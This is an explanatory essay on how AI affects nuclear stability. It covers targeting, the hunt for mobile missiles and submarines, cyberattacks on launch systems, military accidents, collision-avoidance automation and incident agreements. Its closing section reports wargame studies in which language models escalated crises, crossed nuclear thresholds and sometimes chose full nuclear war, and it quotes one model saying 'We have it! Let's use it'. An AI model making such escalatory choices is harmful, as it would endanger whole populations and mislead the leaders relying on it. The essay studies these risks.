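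Better targeting software could lower the error rate and still lead to more errors, because it could let a force strike more targets. Suppose AI halves the share of wrong targets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 but allows four times as many strikes. A force that would have hit 3,250 targets and made about 33 mistakes would then hit 13,000 and make 65. Any of those mistakes could be a strike on a foreign embassy or a nuclear command post.

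In a war with a nuclear-armed state, AI could also help planners avoid nuclear targets. Software that reliably told nuclear missile launchers from conventional ones would let planners leave the nuclear ones alone. It could also warn them that a bunker on the target list belongs to the enemy's nuclear command. There is little evidence that armed forces have used AI this way yet. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, though models have improved greatly since then. Lewis's explanation is that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so nobody builds them. The same is probably true of tools for avoiding nuclear escalation.

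### The same list against a nuclear power

CENTCOM lists ballistic missile sites, command centres, air defences, submarines and military communications among the targets it struck in Iran. The first day's attacks also killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In Russia, China or North Korea, strikes on the same kinds of targets would hit much of what the state needs to control and fire its nuclear forces, and the government might mistake a campaign meant to win a conventional war for the start of an attempt to disarm it. At 1,000 targets a day, much of the damage would be done before diplomats could explain the campaign's purpose.

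Commanders may also be tempted to ask for more sensitive targets if they run out of agreed ones before the enemy gives up. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted, yet the war continued.

### Silos, then trucks

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss how an attacker could threaten a country's nuclear forces. The attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the communications needed to order their use, or intercept the missiles that survive. Strategists call an attack that destroys all the weapons a "splendid first strike".

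Two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, have made the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarises their research, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The improvement came from better guidance. AI had little to do with it, since both sides already know where the silos are. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press adds that accurate attackers can use smaller warheads. The radius a nuclear explosion destroys grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving the average miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead one-eighth as powerful to the same effect. Press expects that conventional weapons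 will soon be able to destroy many of these targets.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they can move and hide. AI matters more for finding these missiles, because satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably collect more data than American analysts can review. Engineers could train software on photographs of the launchers, and China has paraded many of its own through Beijing.

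An hour after a satellite spots a launcher that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Five minutes after the sighting, that area is only about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain shrink both areas. Unclassified studies generally assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so frequent sightings could make an otherwise impossible attack possible. The defender can reverse some of this cheaply. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, and crews can also move at night or under cloud, park in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys.

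Past wars offer some evidence about how well missiles can be hidden. According to the Belfer Center brief, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but sensors have improved a great deal since. In 2026 the United States had those better sensors and AI, and its targets in Iran included ballistic missile sites. O'Connor reports that Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November. This is only indirect evidence that missiles stayed hidden, because Iran may have used drones or newly built missiles. Still, an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have minutes or hours, rather than the months the Americans had.

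### Getting the last few

Missing a few launchers makes little difference in a conventional campaign, but in a nuclear one each missed launcher might destroy a city. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same probability of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is that probability raised to the 100th power.

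| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 | about 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 90% |

An attacker who improves from 90 to 99 per cent goes from almost certain failure to a roughly even chance of success, but attacking would still be reckless.

In reality the launchers' fates would be linked, which could help either side. If the attacker had broken the code that all the launchers use to report their positions, it might find every one. In an extreme case, the code-breaking has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the attacker destroys all 100 launchers if it works and none if it doesn't. On average ten survive, as in the table's first row, but the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent instead of 3 in 100,000. But the first explosions might also warn the remaining crews to scatter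 or fire, making each later launcher harder to destroy and the loss of all 100 even less likely than the table suggests. A decoy good enough to fool the software once could fool it everywhere. The attacker would have to attack to find out which case applied.

Experts disagree about whether it would be worthwhile to destroy most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the rest would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty. Press adds that missile defences could "mop up" some of the surviving missiles. If ten single-warhead missiles survived and the defences had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average. Winter-Levy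 doubts that defences would do so well, because an attacker can add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

### Can AI find submarines?

Submarines are the usual answer to the fear of losing one's nuclear forces. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose everything it hoped to gain.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar almost completely and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are also very quiet, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. AI might help by combining signals too faint to be useful alone, including sonar readings, small disturbances that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that radar satellites might detect. Underwater drones could extend the search.

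The size of the ocean makes even a good detector unreliable. If ten submarines were hidden in a search area of a million patches, a detector that found nine of them but gave a false alarm in one patch in every 1,000 would also produce about 1,000 false contacts. More sensors could rule out the false ones, but a navy would need enormous numbers of drones, some of them in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender can also create false contacts by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

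Recent public evidence consists mostly of expert forecasts. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Press reported in 2023 that even sceptics expected fairly mature quantum sensors, which use quantum effects to make very fine measurements, in about a decade. Even a mature sensor might not be able to find a submarine across an ocean. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable.

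Cold War history supports some of Press's caution. During some periods, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed it was. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because an adversary's breakthrough in finding them can make a country's safest weapons its most vulnerable without any visible sign. But Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, while American ones enter the open ocean directly from both coasts. A breakthrough against one country's fleet would therefore reveal little about how vulnerable another's is.

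### Deception and the limits of seeing everything

RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI will help hiders at least as much as finders. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Marjory Blumenthal wrote that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Geist's later book develops the idea of "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these as combinations of deepfakes, false signals and radar deception.

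Lin, reviewing the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), gives two reasons why more sensors would not reveal everything. The first is that some of the data will be false, and working out which reports to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. The second, from computer science, is that many different battlefields could produce the same sensor readings, and the computing needed to identify the real one can grow faster than any supply of computers. Lin notes that this holds only for the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The argument from false data is stronger, since an enemy who plants decoys is trying to create bad cases. The defender also knows its own launchers and can test its decoys against them, whereas the attacker has to guess.

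Press replies that machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve as data accumulate. This is true when the noise does not change in response, but decoys can be changed, so much depends on which side adapts faster. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make disarming a rival possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike forces to survive, but accept that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability". They worry especially about improvements in software that analyses existing intelligence, because a rival would see nothing new to respond to. A network of sensors across an ocean, by contrast, would take years to build, and rivals would see it being built.

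Those who doubt that a strike could reliably disarm Russia or the United States have the better case. Their main arguments concern obstacles that would remain even with better AI, such as the physics of sound in seawater and the impossibility of rehearsing the strike. Their case is weaker for a small arsenal that depends on a few bases.

### From vulnerability to "use them or lose them"

Fear of a disarming strike could start a nuclear war even if the strike would have failed. The argument runs as follows:

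1. An enemy that struck first could destroy most of a state's nuclear weapons.
2. The state's leader believes this.
3. The leader also believes that the enemy is likely to strike soon.
4. The state has no time to make its weapons safer.
5. Using the weapons now would be better for the state than waiting.
6. The leader therefore has reason to fire first.

Leaders' beliefs about whether an enemy could destroy their nuclear forces matter more than the enemy's actual ability to do so. A weakness that a leader hasn't noticed puts no pressure on that leader to fire, though it may tempt the enemy to attack. Press points out that even those who doubt AI's power to find hidden weapons concede that it will leave nuclear commanders less confident in their own forces. Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, likewise argues that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

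A state can believe that an enemy could attack without expecting it to. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. China kept a vulnerable arsenal for decades and said that it did not need assured retaliation. As China grew more powerful, it began building a force that could survive an attack, which is a slower and safer response than firing first.

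A threatened state often has time to take other steps, such as sending its launchers out of their garrisons or its submarines to sea. But the enemy may see these movements as preparations to attack.

The weakest part of the argument, at least for a weak state, is the claim that firing first is better than waiting. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack anyway, and let r be the share of the damage to their own country that striking first would prevent. Striking first makes war certain, so it reduces the expected damage only if q is greater than 1 − r. If a weak state could prevent 5 per cent of the damage, its leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming. A strong state that could destroy most of its enemy's weapons might prevent 80 per cent, and its leader would only have to be more than 20 per cent sure.

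By this crude calculation, which counts only damage at home, the stronger side has more reason to fire first. The weaker side can make the same calculation and become more afraid. Its leader might also fire for other reasons, such as hoping to shock the enemy into stopping a conventional invasion. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, reports that some observers worry that smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively".

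States are still less likely to fire first deliberately than to take a series of precautions that make accidents more likely. They may build more warheads, drive launchers faster, talk to their crews less often or give junior commanders authority to fire. Some may consider automating retaliation. Press thinks states can avoid the most dangerous of these steps by keeping several kinds of weapon, some hardened and some mobile. An attacker would then have to solve several problems at once, and the defending state's leader would not need to assume the worst about every ambiguous warning.

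### Satellites that serve both kinds of war

Entanglement means that conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same equipment or sit in the same places. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead, and America's nuclear-command satellites also serve conventional forces.

In Lin's scenario, an AI is authorised to attack satellites that supply tracking and targeting data for conventional weapons. The AI's owners may see destroying the satellites as a sensible way to protect ships and airbases. But the other side also relies on them for its nuclear forces, and it knows only that they have stopped working, not whether the attack is over. It might send its mobile missiles into the countryside as a precaution, and the first side's intelligence software could then report this as preparation for a nuclear launch.

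Human commanders could make the same mistake, but they might first ask how the enemy would interpret the attack. An AI would consider this only if its designers had made it part of the task, and it might disable several satellites before anyone could intervene. Armed forces could require a person to approve any attack on a satellite listed as supporting nuclear forces. The list would be incomplete, however, because states keep some of these connections secret. Publishing them would help, but a state might then route its conventional traffic through "nuclear" satellites to protect that traffic.

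Efforts to protect nuclear forces can cause the same alarm. Lalwani notes that a state in a crisis could attack satellites to open gaps in coverage and move its mobile launchers unseen. If the satellites also warned of missile launches, their owner might conclude that the state was blinding it before an attack.

### Disabling missiles before launch

Armed forces use the phrase "left of launch" for plans to stop missiles before they take off, by corrupting their software, sabotaging their parts, jamming the orders to fire them or bombing them on the ground. The phrase refers to a timeline that runs from left to right. In 2017 The New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, in the hope of making test launches fail.

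Cyberattacks on an enemy's nuclear forces are attractive because missiles are so difficult to stop in flight. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a defence that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help attackers find flaws in an enemy's networks. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Because of this danger, American designers keep most nuclear weapons from relying on outside navigation signals. One expert told Press that if enemy weapons accepted such signals in flight, "we'd be in there in a minute".

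An attacker would struggle to know whether a cyberattack would work. Testing the malicious code on the real network would risk discovery, and a model of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about a very secret system. The enemy probably also has backup links that run on different software. A cyberattack might therefore only delay retaliation, which would help an attacker that was also hunting launchers but would not be enough on its own.

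These plans also require earlier decisions. A state that intends to stop a missile before launch must act on a judgement that a launch is coming, and intelligence is least reliable about intentions. If the judgement is wrong, the state has attacked another's nuclear forces when no launch was coming. The roundtable *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that non-nuclear means of paralysing a second strike may create incentives to preempt.

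Secrecy makes the problem worse. The attacker can't reveal the flaw it has found, because the enemy would fix it. If the enemy discovers the intrusion, it can't easily tell whether the code was meant to spy or to disable its missiles, or whether there is more elsewhere. The attacker's leaders may also take greater risks in a conventional war because they believe they can disable the enemy's missiles. Even cutting every link to a capital may not prevent retaliation. If British submarine commanders conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed their country, they open a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to fire.

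## Avoiding collisions and explaining accidents

Armed forces also damage each other's equipment by accident. Pilots fly too close, ships turn the wrong way, and crews fire missiles they only meant to inspect. The affected government then has to decide whether the other side acted on purpose. It may have hours to decide after a collision, but only minutes if a stray missile is still in the air. If it wrongly concludes that the act was deliberate, it may retaliate against a country that does not think it has attacked anyone.

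### Four accidents between nuclear powers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control and landed at a Chinese naval airfield, where China detained the 24 people aboard for 11 days. China announced the collision about 13 hours after it happened and blamed the EP-3 for turning suddenly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). American officials replied that the plane had been flying straight and level on autopilot. They also released video of the same fighter coming within 20 feet of an American plane that January.

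Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who handled the crisis, describes it in an interview published by the diplomatic oral history archive ADST (2016). The American ambassador waited almost 12 hours for a meeting, apparently because China's leaders were planting trees for Arbor Day. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, insisted from the start on calling the collision an "accident", reasoning that the Chinese would not have been so surprised if they had intended it. The dispute ended with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but accepted no blame. It helped that the American crew had survived and that the argument had become about fault and apologies, which diplomats could settle with careful wording.

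In February 2009 the British submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French submarine *Le Triomphant*, each able to carry 16 nuclear missiles, collided underwater in the Atlantic. France announced on 6 February that one of its submarines had hit a submerged object, probably a container. The Courier reports that the French apparently did not realise the object was another submarine. The two governments confirmed the collision only after the British press reported it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nuclear subs collided in Atlantic this month* (2009).

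Missile submarines listen for other vessels but avoid sending out sonar pulses, which would reveal their position. Milmo (2009), in *So, Admiral, what have you got to say*, quotes a naval expert's view that the submarines detected each other too late or not at all. NATO allies tell each other where their submarines patrol to prevent such collisions, and France was understood to take part. Escalation was never likely between allies, but if one of the submarines had been Russian, its captain might have suspected that the other was trailing him, and neither navy would have wanted to say where its submarine had been.

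On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's American operators had to bring it down in the water. *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) relays American accounts that two Russian jets had dumped fuel on the drone and made 19 close passes. Russia denied any contact. The United States released video, and AP reports that its top officer, General Mark Milley, said the harassment was intentional but that it was unclear whether the collision was. American officials believed that senior Russians had approved the harassment, according to Michigan Public (2023).

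The two countries' defence ministers spoke the next day, for the first time since October, and so did their military chiefs. Nobody had been aboard the drone, so Washington had no deaths to respond to. The lack of a crew may also have made the Russian pilots more willing to take risks.

India's accident left the least time. On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally launched a missile, almost certainly a supersonic BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. The Hindu's *Supersonic projectile from India entered our airspace* reports that Pakistani radar followed it for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, the last 3 minutes and 44 seconds over Pakistan. Pakistan said the flight began near the Indian city of Sirsa, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reports that Indian officials said the missile came from near Ambala, about 175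 kilometres away. If the Indian officials are right, Pakistani radar missed about the first three minutes of the flight.

India did not use the hotline between the two armies. It could not stop the missile, because the BrahMos appears to have no self-destruct mechanism. Pakistan suspended flights for nearly six hours and reportedly kept its frontline air bases on alert for five days. According to anonymous sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), Pakistan also prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong.

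Two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). An inquiry later blamed human error and the air force dismissed three officers, Kadidal (2022) reports in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*. The air force said in a court filing that the crew knew the live missiles were still connected to the launcher's junction box and failed to stop their commander from firing, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. One of the dismissed officers calls this account misleading. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* reports that six months after the launch Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who once ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, still maintained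 that it "was no accident".

Luck and timing did much to contain the crisis. The missile was unarmed, killed nobody and landed far from any sensitive military site. The Stimson Center (2024) adds that a ceasefire was holding, that each army was focused on a different border, and that Pakistan's military publicly left it to India to explain the launch. According to The Wire, a lawyer for the Indian government later told a Delhi court that the launch could have led to war. The next stray missile may be harder to dismiss as an accident, because India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025.

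### How a machine avoids a crash

Collision-avoidance software predicts the paths of two objects, checks whether they will come too close, and manoeuvres one of them if so. Suppose another ship is 6,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 10 metres a second. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will pass each other in 600 seconds with 300 metres between them. Software that requires a gap of 1,000 metres would turn or slow its own ship.

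Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. If the other ship is also moving sideways at 1 metre a second, which a radar might miss, the gap after 600 seconds could be 900 metres, or the ship could cross the bow and pass 300 metres away on the other side. A system that acts early will often manoeuvre unnecessarily, but waiting leaves it less room to avoid a collision.

Avoiding the ground is easier because the ground does not move. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into a hillside, the software takes the controls and pulls up at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The delay is deliberate, as one of the design rules listed by Air Combat Command is that the system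 should activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, by its manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the total may have risen. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, the cause of 75 per cent of F-16 deaths. If so, it would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The US Navy is set to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to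 NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Auto GCAS still depends on other equipment. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 without the system disappeared at night after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer that left him unable to see his altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. Many Taiwanese blamed the delay in installing it. But a former F-16 instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so the same fault would have disabled it too.

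### A ship that seemed to lose its steering

Other automation has made a collision more likely. On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker near Singapore when the captain decided to split steering and speed control between two sailors, so that neither had too much to do. During the change, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to a different console. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. While the crew tried to regain control, the ship turned into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

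The steering had worked throughout. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that the crew was using a backup mode without the usual safeguard against accidental transfers. It also says they had left the two propellers running at different power, which helped turn the ship. The investigators blamed training and procedures, but also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the errors more likely. Professional Mariner reports that the Navy decided in 2019 to replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls.

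If the other ship had been a Chinese destroyer, the Americans would probably have said at once that their steering had failed, mistakenly believing it had. Chinese investigators who later learned that the steering had worked all along might have thought the Americans had lied. Governments need to explain accidents quickly, but their first explanation is often wrong, as it was when India blamed a malfunction.

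### When one side wants to get close

Auto GCAS works partly because it does not have to deal with an opponent. The crews of two airliners both want to avoid a collision, and their avoidance systems exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Rival forces may be less willing to coordinate, because each may want the other to turn away first.

Game theorists call this contest chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The numbers below are illustrative and show what one driver gains or loses.

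| | The other driver swerves | The other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Keep going | +1 | −100 |

With these numbers, a driver gains by keeping going only if they are more than 99 per cent sure that the other will swerve. People are rarely that predictable, so both drivers have good reason to be careful. But an opponent who knows that a machine always gives way can force it off course every time at almost no risk, and may do so daily to push patrols out of disputed waters.

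Programming the machine never to give way would be worse, because two such machines would certainly collide. A more sensible design would hold its course as long as that is safe, make only the smallest turn needed, and record everything for a later protest. Its owners could also keep secret the exact distance at which it turns, although an opponent could discover it by approaching repeatedly.

Holding a steady course can also make it easier for another aircraft to come close. The EP-3's pilot sensibly switched on the autopilot near Hainan so that the Chinese would not misread a sudden movement, but this meant that Wang could rely on the big plane to fly straight as he approached. He may have been right about what the Americans would do but misjudged his own flying.

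### Uncrewed ships, satellites and machines that meet

The international collision rules at sea could be exploited against uncrewed vessels. When the paths of two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right must give way. A crewed boat that kept approaching an uncrewed one from the right could therefore make it turn repeatedly and drive it out of an area without breaking the letter of the rules. A human captain would soon recognise the tactic. The rules also require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and allow for the ordinary practice of seamen. Lawyers and engineers still argue over how software can meet these standards.

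In orbit, the problem is more often that operators do not know what the other side's spacecraft will do. Two satellites can approach each other at 10 kilometres a second or more, so operators have to decide on a manoeuvre hours ahead. In December 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had twice dodged satellites of SpaceX's Starlink network, which steer themselves away from collisions automatically. China complained that one of them had been manoeuvring continuously, following a strategy that the Chinese side did not know. The United States replied that the satellites had not come close enough to require a warning. A satellite avoiding debris can look as if it is moving in to inspect or attack another satellite, which would be most alarming if that other satellite relayed nuclear orders or detected missile launches.

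Two automatic systems can also drive each other to extremes when both are working as designed. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that each based its price on the other's. One charged slightly less than its rival and the other about 27 per cent more, so every round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter, until a textbook on flies cost more than 23 million dollars. Opposing drones programmed to answer each provocation with slightly greater force could escalate in the same way, long before a commander could notice.

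*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. To show resolve, players changed how much freedom they gave their machines, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with invented technology can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests one way it could. A player who gives the machines more freedom to signal resolve has less time to correct a mistake.

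### Incident agreements, hotlines and launch notices

The oldest remedy dates from the Cold War, when American and Soviet ships harassed and sometimes collided with each other at sea. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and to signal their intentions. The negotiators set no minimum distance, since captains might have treated one as permission to come that close. Naval officers report incidents to each other directly and review them at regular meetings, which keeps most complaints away from politicians.

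The 1972 agreement defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew, so on its plain wording it did not cover the drone over the Black Sea.

An agreement also helps only if governments use it. The United States and China signed an agreement in 1998 to consult on safety at sea and in the air, but after the Hainan collision China refused to hold talks under it and put its foreign ministry in charge. India and Pakistan did not use the hotline between their directors of military operations in March 2022, but in May 2025 India's foreign secretary said that the two directors had agreed by telephone to stop fighting after four days.

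Launch notifications cover planned launches. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, according to Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. That agreement leaves out cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. The Stimson Center found that two years after the 2022 accident neither country had moved to include them, partly because India presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear and doesn't want to equate them with ballistic ones. Including them would not have produced a warning in 2022, since nobody can give notice of an accident. But if India reliably announced its cruise missile tests, an unannounced missile would look less like a test gone wrong and more like an attack, so a hotline would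 matter even more.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, although its on-site inspections had stopped in 2020 and its data exchanges in 2023. The 1988 agreement on launch notices did not depend on New START. The week the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to reopen a high-level military channel closed since late 2021. The American and Chinese defence chiefs agreed in November 2025 to set up military channels for defusing incidents, though Beijing has often cut such contacts when relations worsened.

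Less has happened on AI. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that multilateral talks on AI and nuclear forces had been limited and had centred on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A drone collision would usually happen long before that decision. At its February 2026 roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists collected more modest ideas, including regular ways to report incidents and work on CATALINK, a proposed crisis network to keep leaders in touch when ordinary communications fail.

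*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, makes the proposal that best fits these cases, an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. No governments are known to have signed one. Such an agreement could extend the 1972 rules to uncrewed craft and name an officer on each side who must answer within minutes when a machine does something alarming.

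That officer would need a convincing explanation. A captain in 1972 could explain what he had meant to do, but the best evidence about a drone is its data log. A navy would be reluctant to give a rival the log because it might reveal how the drone's sensors work and when the drone gives way. The rival would also have reason to suspect that someone had edited it.

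## Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

When a stray missile is in the air or a satellite stops transmitting, leaders have to guess what the other side intends. Some defence specialists want to give them a large language model to help. The model would read incoming reports, predict the enemy's next move or draft options, but it would control no weapons, and the president would still make the decision. Researchers have begun to test how such models handle nuclear crises. Some of the results are alarming, but they are easy to misread.

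### What an adviser would do

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists summarising documents and predicting an adversary's moves among the likely uses of language models. Summarising is the more modest use, but it has the same dangers as any system that combines intelligence reports. For example, a summary may repeat a rumour and leave out the doubts about it.

A model could also play the enemy, as officers do in wargames. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluates an AI opponent in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, and notes that this use has received far less attention than AI as a tool for making decisions.

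The most ambitious proposal is for the Pentagon to use language models to understand escalation pathways, or where each military option might lead. Peters (2026) makes the case for this in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank. In Peters's example, American planners want to destroy a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model with profiles of China's leaders and aims and of the state of both sides' forces might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters made up these numbers to show what an answer would look like. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several, and people would still choose the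 targets.

Peters is right that planners have to make such guesses anyway, so the fair comparison is with human guesswork. But nobody could check the 10 per cent figure. A weather forecaster's "10 per cent chance of rain" can be checked by counting whether it rains on about one in ten of the days with that forecast, and there are thousands of days to count. There is no comparable record of nuclear crises. Peters concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts an enemy's response better than people do, but the dispute is over whether it does.

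Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could start one by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. *Managing Escalation* adds that two supposed strengths of AI, its speed and its lack of emotion, may be weaknesses in a crisis.

### The first wargames

The early evidence came from two studies in 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 set actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though they appeared in most of the models. A well-known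 line from the study, "We have it! Let's use it", came from an unmodified version of GPT-4, as Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports. Officials would be unlikely to consult an unmodified model.

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices.

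Later researchers addressed some of the gaps in this work. In one study, the crises were longer and the players could bluff. In another, the countries were real and every question was asked several times.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Payne based the countries loosely on the early Cold War, and gave one the larger nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played both of the other models six times and itself once.

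In each turn, the model assessed the situation, forecast what its opponent would do, and then made its decision. It chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. If a move involved nuclear weapons, even as a signal, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that it would be replaced with an action one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the harsher action but was not told it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

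The table shows how often each model reached the upper part of the scale in its own games.

| Model | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | Reached a threat against cities, or worse | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

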